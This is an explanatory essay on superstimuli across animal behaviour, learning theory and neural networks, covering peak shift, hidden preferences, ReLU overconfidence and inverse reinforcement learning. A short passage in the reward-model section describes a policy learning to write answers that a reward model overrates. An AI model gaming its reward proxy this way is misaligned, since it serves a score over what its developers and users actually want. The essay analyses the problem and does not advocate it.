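# What Responses to Superstimuli Reveal About a Learned System's Objectives

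## What a superstimulus is and why it raises a question about values

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an input that draws a stronger response than any of the natural inputs that shaped the response. The term comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and the usual example is a gull chick. Gulls feed their young by regurgitation, and a newly hatched chick prompts this by pecking at its parent's bill. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes how a chick pecks faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, held out by an experimenter, than at the bill. The rod looks little like an adult gull and provides no food.

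The chick may want red striped things, or it may want food and mistake the rod for a source of it. "Want" may also be the wrong word for anything a day-old chick does. The same uncertainty arises with artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers can search for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network, or for the text that gets the highest score from it, and what they find often looks nothing like the training examples. If the strongest response shows what a system values, such a search could reveal its goals. But the response may only show where the system's recognition fails, in which case the search produces a list of defects, and anyone who mistook them for goals would badly misjudge the system.

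### Where the term comes from

Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two of the founders of ethology, developed the ideas behind the term in the 1930s and 1940s. They held that innate behaviour depends on only a few parts of a situation, and that the animal ignores the rest even when its sense organs register it. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) called these parts "sign stimuli" and called the mechanism in the nervous system that links them to a particular reaction the "innate releasing mechanism". For example, an English robin defending its territory attacks a bare tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Because so few features are enough, an experimenter can try to build an object that has more of them than any real bird. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Nikolaas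 Tinbergen*, he discovered at the end of the 1930s that birds preferred to brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and colour. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck published the experiments with the red rod in 1950, and Ross-Smith traces the terms "supernormal stimuli" and "superstimuli" to that paper and to Tinbergen's writing of 1953.

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, were using the word by 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization" is dated 16 March of that year on the forum mirror GreaterWrong. Its example is a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where humans evolved. The post describes the candy bar's taste as a point that "wasn't in the training dataset", so it was already comparing evolution to machine learning.

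Later definitions differ in whether they refer to desires. The Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* entry defines superstimuli as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything ancestral could, at a cost to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. *Machine Love* (2023), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also refers to goods that stimulate our desires. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* uses the older wording, in which a supernormal stimulus elicits a stronger response than the natural stimuli for which the response evolved. The older wording suits a question about values better because it leaves open whether any desire lies behind the response. If a candy bar satisfies a desire better than fruit does, then the desire was for sweetness and not for nourishment, and a definition should not settle that in advance.

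### Three readings of the chick's response

On the *feature reading*, the chick values redness, thinness and stripes for themselves, and its parent's bill has them only to a modest degree. The chick is no more mistaken than a person who enjoys the sweetness of a sweetener while knowing it has no calories.

On the *fooled-detector reading*, the chick values food, or the parent that brings it, but its detector misidentifies the rod. A detector is the part of a system that estimates from an input what is present in the world. Long red things around a hatchling's nest are mostly bills or food, and the rod has the features that distinguish them in a purer form, so the chick mistakes it for an unusually clear example of one or the other. Ross-Smith cites an observation that chicks peep at models of an adult's head but stay fairly quiet while pecking at rods, which suggests that they take the rods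 for food rather than a parent.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas develops this reading in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016). On his account, an animal can respond to its surroundings only if it has an inner state that becomes more likely when some condition holds, and a second mechanism that uses this state as a sign of the condition and produces suitable behaviour. When the environment changes, the inner state may arise without the condition, which Cofnas calls misrepresentation. Or the state may be correct while the behaviour no longer does any good, which he calls misresponse. He classifies supernormal stimuli as cases of misrepresentation.

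Another of his cases, taken from the philosopher Fred Dretske, shows how much depends on that choice. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the pull towards magnetic north also points downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that these bacteria avoid. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up. Cofnas holds that it misrepresents the direction of low-oxygen water, but one could just as well hold that it was always following magnetic north and still does so correctly. He rules this out with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, on which an inner state represents the conditions that the mechanism using it needs in order to do what natural selection favoured that mechanism for. The theory is coherent, but it makes whether an animal is fooled depend on the history of its species, and no observation of what the animal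 does now could overturn that verdict. So we cannot use the theory to find out whether a chick today is after the thing that its ancestors needed.

The *response-only reading* explains the chick's behaviour without values. The chick has a response function, a mapping from inputs to strength of response, and once we know the mapping, asking what the chick wants teaches us nothing more. Much in Tinbergen's paper supports this reading. A domestic hen runs to the rescue when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen, but does nothing when she can see a chick struggling under a glass dome and can't hear it. Tinbergen concluded that the animal reacts to "a bundle of sign stimuli" and not to an object, and that each releasing mechanism belongs to only one reaction. The male grayling butterfly chases paper models of any colour during its mating flight but prefers yellow and blue when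 it forages, so it has no general attitude to yellow.

The hen's behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears, because a hen that valued her chicks' safety but could detect danger only by hearing would behave the same way. Tinbergen also limited the claim to innate behaviour. In one experiment he reports, a male cichlid fish raised alone courted a silvery ball, while males raised with other cichlids courted only live females. Experience had made the response far more selective. The response-only reading is therefore most plausible for a newly hatched animal, and less plausible for one that has learned something about what it is responding to. Attributing values to an animal becomes useful when it predicts behaviour that the known response function does not, for instance that a hungry chick would give up on the rod and try a quite different way of getting fed.

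Biologists have not settled why gull chicks respond to the rod. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod appeals to inborn food preferences, but could not rule out that the response is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system.

### What shaped a system and what the system pursues

Stating this clearly requires a distinction between what evolution or training favoured in a system and what the system acts to bring about. Philosophers of biology call the first a trait's selected effects, meaning the effects that explain why the trait spread. The second is the system's learned objective, a phrase that here covers evolved systems as well as trained ones. Cofnas gives an example in which the two differ. Cats evolved a learning mechanism that ties hunger to hunting, but a housecat whose owner gives it a treat each time it shakes hands will learn to shake hands when it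 is hungry. Natural selection favoured the mechanism because it led to hunting, the owner rewarded the handshake, and the cat is presumably trying to get food. "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", the title of a post that the Alignment Forum lists under superstimuli, expresses the same distinction. Animals carry out behaviours that once helped their ancestors to reproduce, but they need not be trying to reproduce.

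In machine learning, a policy is the trained system that chooses actions or writes answers. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure scores what the policy does with a number called a reward, then adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Reward shapes a policy somewhat as survival shaped the gull, but neither system necessarily pursues what shaped it. A policy that earned high reward for polite answers might aim at politeness, at reward, or at pleasing whoever is reading, or it might have nothing that should be called an aim.

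For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers instead collect human judgements of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score then serves as the reward. This score is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the developers want. Sweetness was a proxy for nourishment in the same sense.

A proxy is reliable only for inputs like those it was learned from. The training distribution is the range of inputs a system met during training and how often it met each kind. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike them. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from examples with three to five tines and is then shown a fork with two or six. The material, overall shape and lighting are familiar, but the number of tines is new, and the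 network is quite likely to get it wrong. The six-tined fork is out of distribution, but it isn't a superstimulus, because a superstimulus would have to trigger the answer "fork" more strongly than any fork in the training set.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered to make a network err, often through changes too small for a person to notice. A superstimulus is defined instead by the strong response it produces, whether or not that response is wrong. An input can be both, such as a patch of noise that a network labels as a fork with more confidence than it gives any photograph of a fork.

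Researchers can search for such inputs deliberately. With images, the standard method is gradient ascent on the input. The researcher picks a response to increase, starts from an arbitrary image such as random noise, and computes the gradient, which is a list of how much the response would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats this many times while keeping the network fixed. Without a constraint to keep the image close to a photograph, the search tends to leave the training distribution. Text needs other methods or a workaround because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts.

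### Features, reward models and policies

The word "response" covers several things in a network, and a superstimulus for one of them need not be a superstimulus for the others.

A feature is a property that a unit inside the network responds to, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a case similar to the gull's rod. The study used gradient ascent on the input of a model that predicts human brain activity, to maximize the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The resulting image drove the predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. The search found an image that activates the model's face-related directions more strongly than photographs can, but the paper adds that the model is not treating the image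 as a face in any everyday sense. It makes little sense to ask what a feature values, since a feature takes no action. Its superstimuli are evidence about what it is tuned to, and the feature may turn out to be one component of a detector.

For a reward model, a superstimulus is an answer that scores higher than any of the good answers in its training data, whether or not people would like it. A reward model does not act in the world, but its job is known to be predicting human judgements, so anyone can check a suspiciously high score by asking people to judge the answer. If they dislike it, the score was a prediction error.

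Only the policy acts, so only it can have a learned objective in the sense given above. A superstimulus for a policy would be an input or outcome that it chose, or worked for, over everything it met in training. This is easy to confuse with a superstimulus for the reward model. A policy trained on a reward model's scores may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers are superstimuli for the reward model. As with the chick, the question is whether the policy seeks high scores, favours that style of answer for its own sake, or has merely acquired a habit of writing that way.

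The question is easy to answer when a programmer has written the values by hand. *Machine Love* simulates an agent with a hierarchy of needs based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's, and adds places that appeal to the agent more than ordinary ones but satisfy its need more slowly. With these places added, the agent met a lower level of need on the hierarchy, on average. The meaning of its attraction to them is not in dispute, because appeal and need are separate quantities in the program. A trained network's quantities are not labelled in this way.

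A gull chick presumably has rough counterparts of all these parts: cells in its visual system tuned to colour and shape, some process that registers whether a peck brought food, and the pecking. The pecking rate measures only the last of these, so it doesn't show which stage makes the chick peck more at the rod than at the bill. In a network, researchers can at least measure each part separately.

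## Why the strongest response can lie outside past experience

Nobody can list everything that shaped a gull chick's pecking, since most of it happened to the chick's ancestors. Experimental psychologists avoid this problem by training a response themselves. They decide which stimuli bring food and which do not, then test the animal on stimuli it has never encountered. Often one of the new stimuli draws the strongest response, even though the animal was never rewarded for responding to it.

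### Hanson's pigeons

The classic case is an experiment H. M. Hanson published in 1959. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a small disc for food when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green. One group had no further training. The other groups also saw a longer wavelength, between 555 and 590 nm depending on the group, but got no food for pecking at it. Hanson then stopped giving food, showed each bird a range of wavelengths and counted the pecks.

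Birds that had seen only a 550 nm light pecked most at about 550 nm, and less the further a light was from that wavelength in either direction. Psychologists call this curve a generalisation gradient. Birds that had learned to tell a rewarded 550 nm light from an unrewarded one pecked most at a light that had never brought them food, at about 540 nm when the two training lights were close together. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999) point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the peak shifted further when the unrewarded light was nearer to 550 nm. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response after discrimination training goes to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Other species show it too, though not always as clearly. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports only a weak shift in bumblebees,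 which visited the neighbouring new stimulus about as often as the rewarded one.

Kenneth Spence had worked out an explanation in 1937. Rewarding an animal at one wavelength builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at that wavelength and fades on both sides in a bell-shaped curve. Withholding reward at another wavelength builds up a similar curve of inhibition, and the animal's response is the first curve minus the second. Suppose the rewarded wavelength is 550 nm and the unrewarded one is 560 nm. The excitation curve is flat at its 550 nm peak, while the inhibition curve is still rising there. A small step down from 550 nm therefore reduces inhibition more than excitation, and the net response increases. If both curves have a standard deviation of 15 nm and the inhibitory one is half as tall, the net response is 0.60 at 550 nm, 0.64 at 545 nm and 0.60 again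 at 540 nm.

If Spence was right, unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should have opposing effects that cancel out, leaving the peak in place. *When time matters* describes conditioning experiments with that design, in which no peak shift appeared. The point of weakest response should also shift, away from the rewarded stimulus. Norman Guttman looked for this in 1965. He first rewarded pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, so that they responded well to all of them, and then trained them to discriminate 550 from 560 nm. The birds pecked least at a wavelength beyond the unrewarded one, farther from the rewarded one.

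Spence's subtraction has held up less well. Hanson's discriminating birds pecked faster at their new peak than the other birds did at 550 nm, which subtraction cannot explain. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* found that multiplying excitation and inhibition fitted the ants' responses better than adding them. In the multiplied version, an ant responds if the odour excites it and nothing inhibits it. Spence's argument about slopes still holds, because a step away from the unrewarded stimulus still loses almost no excitation. A worse problem is that Spence had to assume bell-shaped responses, and some responses do not have that shape.

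### Measuring how stimuli overlap

Ghirlanda and Enquist derive the shapes from the sense organs. They represent a stimulus s as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor cell, recording how active that cell becomes. To compare two stimuli, they multiply the activities cell by cell and add up the products. The result, written a·b, is the overlap of a and b (mathematicians call it the scalar product). The animal has learned, or inherited, a strong response to s+ and a weak one to s−. The model ranks any other stimulus by

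d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

and a higher d means a stronger response. It doesn't say how much stronger.

In this example, an eye has two receptors. The rewarded stimulus is s+ = (0.6, 0.3) and the unrewarded one is s− = (0.4, 0.5). The overlap of s+ with itself is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45, and its overlap with s− is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39, so d(s+) = 0.45 − 0.39 = 0.06. The other rows of the table follow the same way.

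| Stimulus | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | d(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5), unrewarded | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.4), halfway | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.3), rewarded | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| (0.8, 0.1), never seen | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The unseen stimulus (0.8, 0.1) scores more than twice as high as s+, the stimulus that brought food. It also overlaps with s+ more than s+ overlaps with itself, so overlap is not the same as resemblance. The new stimulus is exactly as far from s+ as s− is, so an animal whose response weakened with distance from s+ would respond equally to both.

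The rise is general. Every stimulus on the straight line through s− and s+ has the form s(x) = x s+ + (1 − x) s−, where x = 0 gives the unrewarded stimulus, x = 1 the rewarded one, and x greater than 1 everything beyond it. Putting this into the formula for d gives

d(s(x)) = ‖s+ − s−‖² x + (s−·s+ − s−·s−)

where ‖s+ − s−‖² is the squared distance between the two training stimuli. That distance is positive whenever they differ, so d goes up with x at a constant rate and has no reason to stop at x = 1. In the example the rate is 0.08 for each unit of x, and (0.8, 0.1) is the point x = 2.

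The response stops increasing only when a receptor reaches its limit. On this line, that happens at (0.9, 0), where the second cell's activity reaches zero. If the experimenter could set both cells freely, the best stimulus would be (1, 0), with the first cell fully active and the second off. From this optimum, we can tell which direction training favored and how far the cells can go. Many other pairs of training stimuli that differ in the same direction would produce the same optimum.

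### Where responses keep rising and where they stop

Increasing loudness or brightness traces a nearly straight line in this space, because a more intense stimulus makes the same cells more active. The model therefore predicts that responding will keep rising past the rewarded intensity, and experimental results mostly match this. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) trained two groups of rats on noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding one group for responding to the quieter noise and the other for responding to the louder. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports a similar effect for size, with rats trained on a panel 50 cm wide responding more strongly to one of 100 cm. In *Intensity generalisation*, Ghirlanda argues that models based on similarity are hard to reconcile with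 results on intensity, because no stimulus can be more similar to the rewarded stimulus than that stimulus itself.

Wavelength behaves differently because each colour receptor in the eye is most sensitive to one wavelength and responds less to those on either side. As the light moves away from the unrewarded wavelength, the activity of the cells that distinguish the two training lights at first shifts further towards the rewarded side. Past a certain point, the light leaves these cells' range and they stop responding. A series of wavelengths therefore traces a curve through the space of receptor activities, and d rises and then falls along it. The model reproduces Hanson's result that the peak moves further when the training lights are closer together. It also explains why the birds trained at 550 nm alone showed no shift. Without an unrewarded light, only the overlap with s+ matters, and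 among stimuli of equal intensity, s+ itself has the largest overlap.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's later review, *A century of generalization* (2003), found the same division in animals from insects to humans. When a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to familiar stimuli and is not much higher there than at the familiar stimuli themselves. When the change adds or removes stimulation, the response often rises steadily, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. The pattern hardly depends on whether the animal learned the response or inherited it. The review also found no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormal stimulation.

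The worked example above does not fit neatly into this division. Both training stimuli and the unseen one have a total activity of 0.9, so the change only rearranges stimulation, yet the model predicts that the response keeps rising. The usual rearrangements, such as changes of colour or pitch, follow curves through receptor space, while the example follows a straight line. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a test with two white lamps, one bright and one dim in the rewarded stimulus, with the brightnesses swapped in the unrewarded one. Making the rewarded stimulus's bright lamp brighter and its dim lamp dimmer should strengthen the response, although the total light stays the same. The closest evidence they could offer was a 1937 study of ringed plovers. The birds chose artificial eggs with black speckles on white over their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. If the sandy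 background of the nest acts as s−, an egg with more contrast lies beyond s+. But the study used only one kind of artificial egg, and Ghirlanda and Enquist call their reading of it provisional.

The model also cannot explain some findings. Pigeons that learn to respond to a line at one angle show an ordinary bell-shaped gradient for other angles, even though lines at different angles all overlap in the same small region near their centre. To explain this, the model would need to work on the output of later stages of vision, about which much less is known. A further complication is that people can learn a rule such as "the greener, the better" and apply it far beyond the examples they have seen. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift appears when something hinders the use of rules.

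Of these studies, the one on rats gives the best evidence on the question of values. Responding rose with loudness in one group of rats and fell in the other, depending on which noise had brought the reward. If rats simply liked loud noise, responding would have risen in both groups. The extreme that a rat favours therefore results from the contrast it learned. Zebra finches show a rare parallel outside the conditioning laboratory. They learn early in life to tell the sexes apart by their parents' appearance, and males prefer a beak colour that differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

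### Selection that acts on one side

Natural selection can supply the same kind of contrast for inherited responses that a trainer supplies for learned ones. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, traced supernormal stimuli to asymmetrical selection. For example, a bird that rolls eggs back into its nest might also find pebbles and fragments smaller than an egg nearby. Birds that waste effort on these raise fewer young, so selection works against responding to small objects. If nothing egg-like and larger than an egg ever turns up near the nest, a strong response to giant eggs does the bird no harm, and selection does not weaken it.

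With asymmetry alone, the response to giant eggs could be strong, weak or different in every bird. A reliable preference for the larger egg also requires a mechanism that continues in the direction selection has pushed it, such as the one the overlap model describes. Together, the asymmetry and this mechanism explain why the same exaggeration works on most members of a species although none of their ancestors met it. They also give a reason to expect exceptions. Where both larger and smaller impostors were common, the response should peak near the real egg, because selection would have acted on both sides, as in the experiments with two unrewarded stimuli.

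### Simulated networks with hidden preferences

In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tried to show the effect emerging on its own. They built a small neural network with an artificial retina of six by six cells, ten intermediate units and one output unit that accepted or rejected the image on the retina. The images were crude birds made of filled squares. Enquist and Arak trained the network to accept males of its own species, which had tails two squares long, and to reject males of another species, which had tails one square long. After training, the output was stronger for a tail longer than any in the training images. Enquist and Arak called such tendencies hidden preferences and proposed that they could drive the evolution of exaggerated male ornaments. Nothing during training reveals these preferences. An animal's perceptual tendency to respond to signals it has not met before is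 also known as receiver bias.

Kamo, working with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, rebuilt the network and trained it by simulated evolution, but could not reproduce the result (*Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, 2000). In each generation, twenty networks judged 150 images: 50 of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 random patterns that they had to reject. The ten best networks each left two copies, with small random changes to their connections. After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the two-square tail 98.1 per cent of the time and the one-square tail 2.6 per cent of the time. They accepted a three-square tail often, but significantly less often than the correct one. The researchers also tested tails of fractional length, with a grey square at the end, and did not find a smaller shift either.

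Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak stopped training too early or chose their random patterns badly, but their description of the procedure is not detailed enough for anyone to check. The random patterns do matter. When all of them had only two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with oversized wings almost as often as the correct one, because little in their training had taught them to reject large shapes. This is Staddon's asymmetry again, but even here the exaggerated bird was not a superstimulus. Training without any random patterns raised the response to unfamiliar images in general but produced no superstimulus either. Peak shift is therefore not inevitable in a network with intermediate units, since such a network can learn a response that falls off on both sides of the target.

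Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford raised another objection in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995). They argued that networks this simple may respond to exaggerated signals in ways that only look like peak shift in animals, so a match between the two would prove little about animal perception.

A related 1994 simulation by Enquist and Arak had a similar problem. Networks and signals evolved together, and the signals became bright and symmetrical, which suggested a hidden preference for symmetry. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and got the same symmetry. The original had shown each pattern in only four orientations, a quarter turn apart. When they used sixteen orientations, the signals drifted towards a single solid colour and even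 patterns that started out symmetrical lost their structure, which showed that the symmetry had come from the quarter turns. In a longer version of the paper, *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, Bullock and Cliff (1996) attributed the bright colours partly to the mutation rule, which pushed colours towards the ends of their range, and partly to the way simple networks favour extreme inputs.

These criticisms weaken the larger claim most, that every recognition system has the same built-in preferences and that ornaments evolved to satisfy them. The narrower claim, that receiver biases can lead to costly exaggeration under some conditions, has held up better. Kamo later sided with Enquist, and *The evolution of signal form* (Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) found support for the narrower claim in new simulations. More recent work has also replaced the simplified artificial retinas with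 more realistic inputs. *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles* trained networks to tell leaves from bark using the signals that the beetles' photoreceptors would send, then tested them on the colours of insect traps. It also compared a simple measure based on those signals with the number of beetles caught in the field, a check that the 1990s simulations lacked.

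### Linear and ReLU models far from their data

Researchers can calculate the extrapolation exactly for trained networks, at least in simple parts of them. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to detect some property, such as whether a text is in French. One common method sets the weights to the average activation for French texts minus the average for other texts. This is the overlap model with averages in place of single stimuli, because s·s+ − s·s− equals s·(s+ − s−). In the example with two receptors, the weights are 0.2 and −0.2. The score keeps rising as the activation moves further in the direction of the weights, even beyond the highest-scoring text in the training set and into activations that perhaps no text produces. If the probe converts its score into a probability, that probability approaches 1.

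Many reward models end in a weighted sum, called the reward head, which turns the network's final activations into a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. For a given pair, with the rest of the network fixed, each training step moves the weights in the direction of the chosen answer's activations minus the rejected answer's. A head trained on one pair, starting from zero, would therefore rank answers by how far their activations extend in that direction. An unusual answer can then be a superstimulus for the reward model even if no person has approved of anything like it. The practical effect depends on which activations real text can produce. Many language models rescale their final activations to a roughly fixed length, which limits the score. The score is then highest when the activations point in the same direction as the weights,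 which need not match any training example.

Many deeper networks become linear as an input is scaled up, though they are nonlinear overall. A common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. As any input x is multiplied by an ever larger number t, it crosses from region to region, but there are only finitely many, and it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as t grows.

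Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that such classifiers almost always become highly confident far from anything they were trained on. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. If one class's score grows faster than the others, its lead increases without limit and its probability tends to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and multiplying an input by t gives one of them a lead of 0.5 times t. The network's confidence is 62 per cent at t = 1, 99.3 per cent at t = 10 and above 99.99 per cent at t = 20. Multiplying an input by t amounts to increasing its intensity, so this resembles the rats' response to noise more than the pigeons' response to colour.

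Images limit the effect because pixel brightness is bounded. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, confidence then cannot come arbitrarily close to certainty, though it can still be high on inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. For this case, Hein and colleagues trained the network to be unsure about inputs from outside the data. Near each of these inputs, they also searched for the one that raised the network's confidence most, and trained on that as well. Confidence far from the data fell sharply, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score provably overtakes the others far from the data. Both remedies weaken the network's response beyond the familiar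 examples, whereas nothing comparable limited the responses of the simulated birds with the two-square random patterns.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the networks' predictions became linear almost as soon as they left the range of the training data, along any direction from the origin. They proved this for networks with two layers. Such a network extrapolates correctly if the true relation is linear and the training examples are varied enough. Otherwise its predictions outside that range are wrong, however well it fits the data. The problem does not seem to be limited to ReLU. Many current networks use a smoother unit called GELU, which grows in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output grew in magnitude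 in both directions, rather than leveling out in one as a single unit does.

None of these calculations depends on the system's goal. A pigeon working for grain and a pigeon working for water would get the same d from the same two lights, and a classifier that names digits has no preference about their brightness. A superstimulus can therefore arise in a system that places no value on the extreme. The calculations do not rule out such a value, because a pigeon that had come to like 540 nm light for itself would peck at the same disc.

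## What a strong response can and cannot identify

How fast a bird pecks depends on what it takes to be in front of it, and also on how much that matters to it. A simple formula keeps these apart:

r(x) = Σ P(z|x) V(z)

The input x might be the sight of a rod, and r(x) is the strength of the response to it. Each z is a possible state of the world, such as "a parent with food is here". P(z|x) is the probability the system's detector assigns to that state when it receives x, and V(z) is the value the system places on the state. We multiply probability by value for each state, and Σ means we add up the results.

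An experimenter chooses x and measures r but cannot observe P or V. A superstimulus is an x with an unusually high r, and either P or V could be responsible. The formula is itself an assumption. A day-old chick may compute nothing like it, and on the response-only reading the chick has no V to discover. Assuming the formula makes it easier to infer values from responses, because the values then exist and combine with beliefs in a simple way, but they are still hard to recover.

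### Two chicks that peck alike

Suppose a chick pecks at its parent's bill with a strength of 0.7 and at the red rod with a strength of 0.9 (the figures are invented). A chick that mistakes the rod for a parent could respond this way. Say it values the presence of a parent with food at 1 and everything else at 0, and its detector puts the probability that one is present at 0.7 when it sees the bill and 0.9 when it sees the rod. Its responses are then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to the bill and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to the rod.

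A chick that seeks red contrast could also respond more strongly to the rod than to the bill. This chick is indifferent to parents and values how sharply red stands out from its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bill has a contrast of 0.7 and the rod 0.9, and the chick perceives both correctly. Its responses are again 0.7 and 0.9, but now the numbers come from V, while P is 1 for the true contrast.

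A chick that valued a parent at 2 and gave it probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45 would peck in the same way, as would many others. Testing more rods would not help much, because as long as pecking depends only on red contrast, either a suitable P or a suitable V will reproduce any curve the experimenter finds.

To tell the fooled chick from the red-seeking one, the experimenter has to change the evidence about food and leave the colour alone. Suppose real parents deliver food in half of all bouts of pecking, and the rod never does. If the fooled chick used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its estimate that the rod is a parent would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.82 after one bout without food. It would fall to 0.69 after two bouts, below its response to the bill, and to 0.12 after six. The red-seeking chick would keep responding at 0.9. The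 experimenter could also cover the parent's bill with a dull grey sleeve with a contrast of only 0.1 and let the parent feed the chick. If only parents bring food, a single feed would make the fooled chick certain that the bill belongs to a parent.

| Stimulus | Fooled chick | Red-seeking chick |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rod, at first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rod, after six bouts without food | 0.12 | 0.9 |
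| Grey bill, after it has brought food | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Varying hunger can also distinguish the two chicks, because hunger affects V but not P. If a full stomach cuts the value of a parent with food to 0.1, the fooled chick's responses fall to 0.07 and 0.09, while the red-seeking chick's do not change.

All these predictions rest on assumptions that the pecking data do not establish. The fooled chick must be able to learn from missing food, and the other chick's liking for red must not wear off with repetition or a full stomach. Boredom is fairly easy to check by giving a second group of chicks the same number of bouts with a rod that does bring food. Conditioning is harder to rule out, because unrewarded pecks may simply become weaker. The response would then fall as the fooled-detector reading predicts, even though the chick never believed anything about the rod.

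### Inferring rewards from choices

In machine learning, the attempt to recover values from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches an agent act in a known environment and tries to work out the reward function that the agent is maximising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it a key issue that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a constant reward fits every possible behaviour, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does is always acting optimally.

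Some of the ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling every reward changes no preference between outcomes. Some arises only because the observer has seen the agent in one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show how an observer can reduce this ambiguity by choosing several environments and watching the agent behave optimally in them. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues (2021) give conditions under which the policies of two agents with the same reward function determine that function up to a constant.

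These results hold only if the agent is optimal, or close to it in some known way. A common assumption is that agents choose better options more often, but with some noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers separately arrived at the same formula for this: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(Q/σ). Q is the option's expected value, including its later consequences, and σ measures the noise. If a chick offered both objects chose the rod 9 times out of 16, then the rod's Q would exceed the bill's by σ × ln(9/7), or about a quarter of σ. But Q is an expectation, so it depends partly on the chick's beliefs. The choices give us something like r, which we still have to divide into P and V.

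The estimation methods in Rawat and Rust's survey usually measure how the world responds to each action and assume that the decision maker expects the same. This can work very well. They describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption suits travellers because most people know roughly where a road leads. It can fail for a chick facing its first rod, which may not know that rods do not give food. An observer who assumed that the chick knew this would have to conclude that it finds pecking at rods worthwhile for its own sake.

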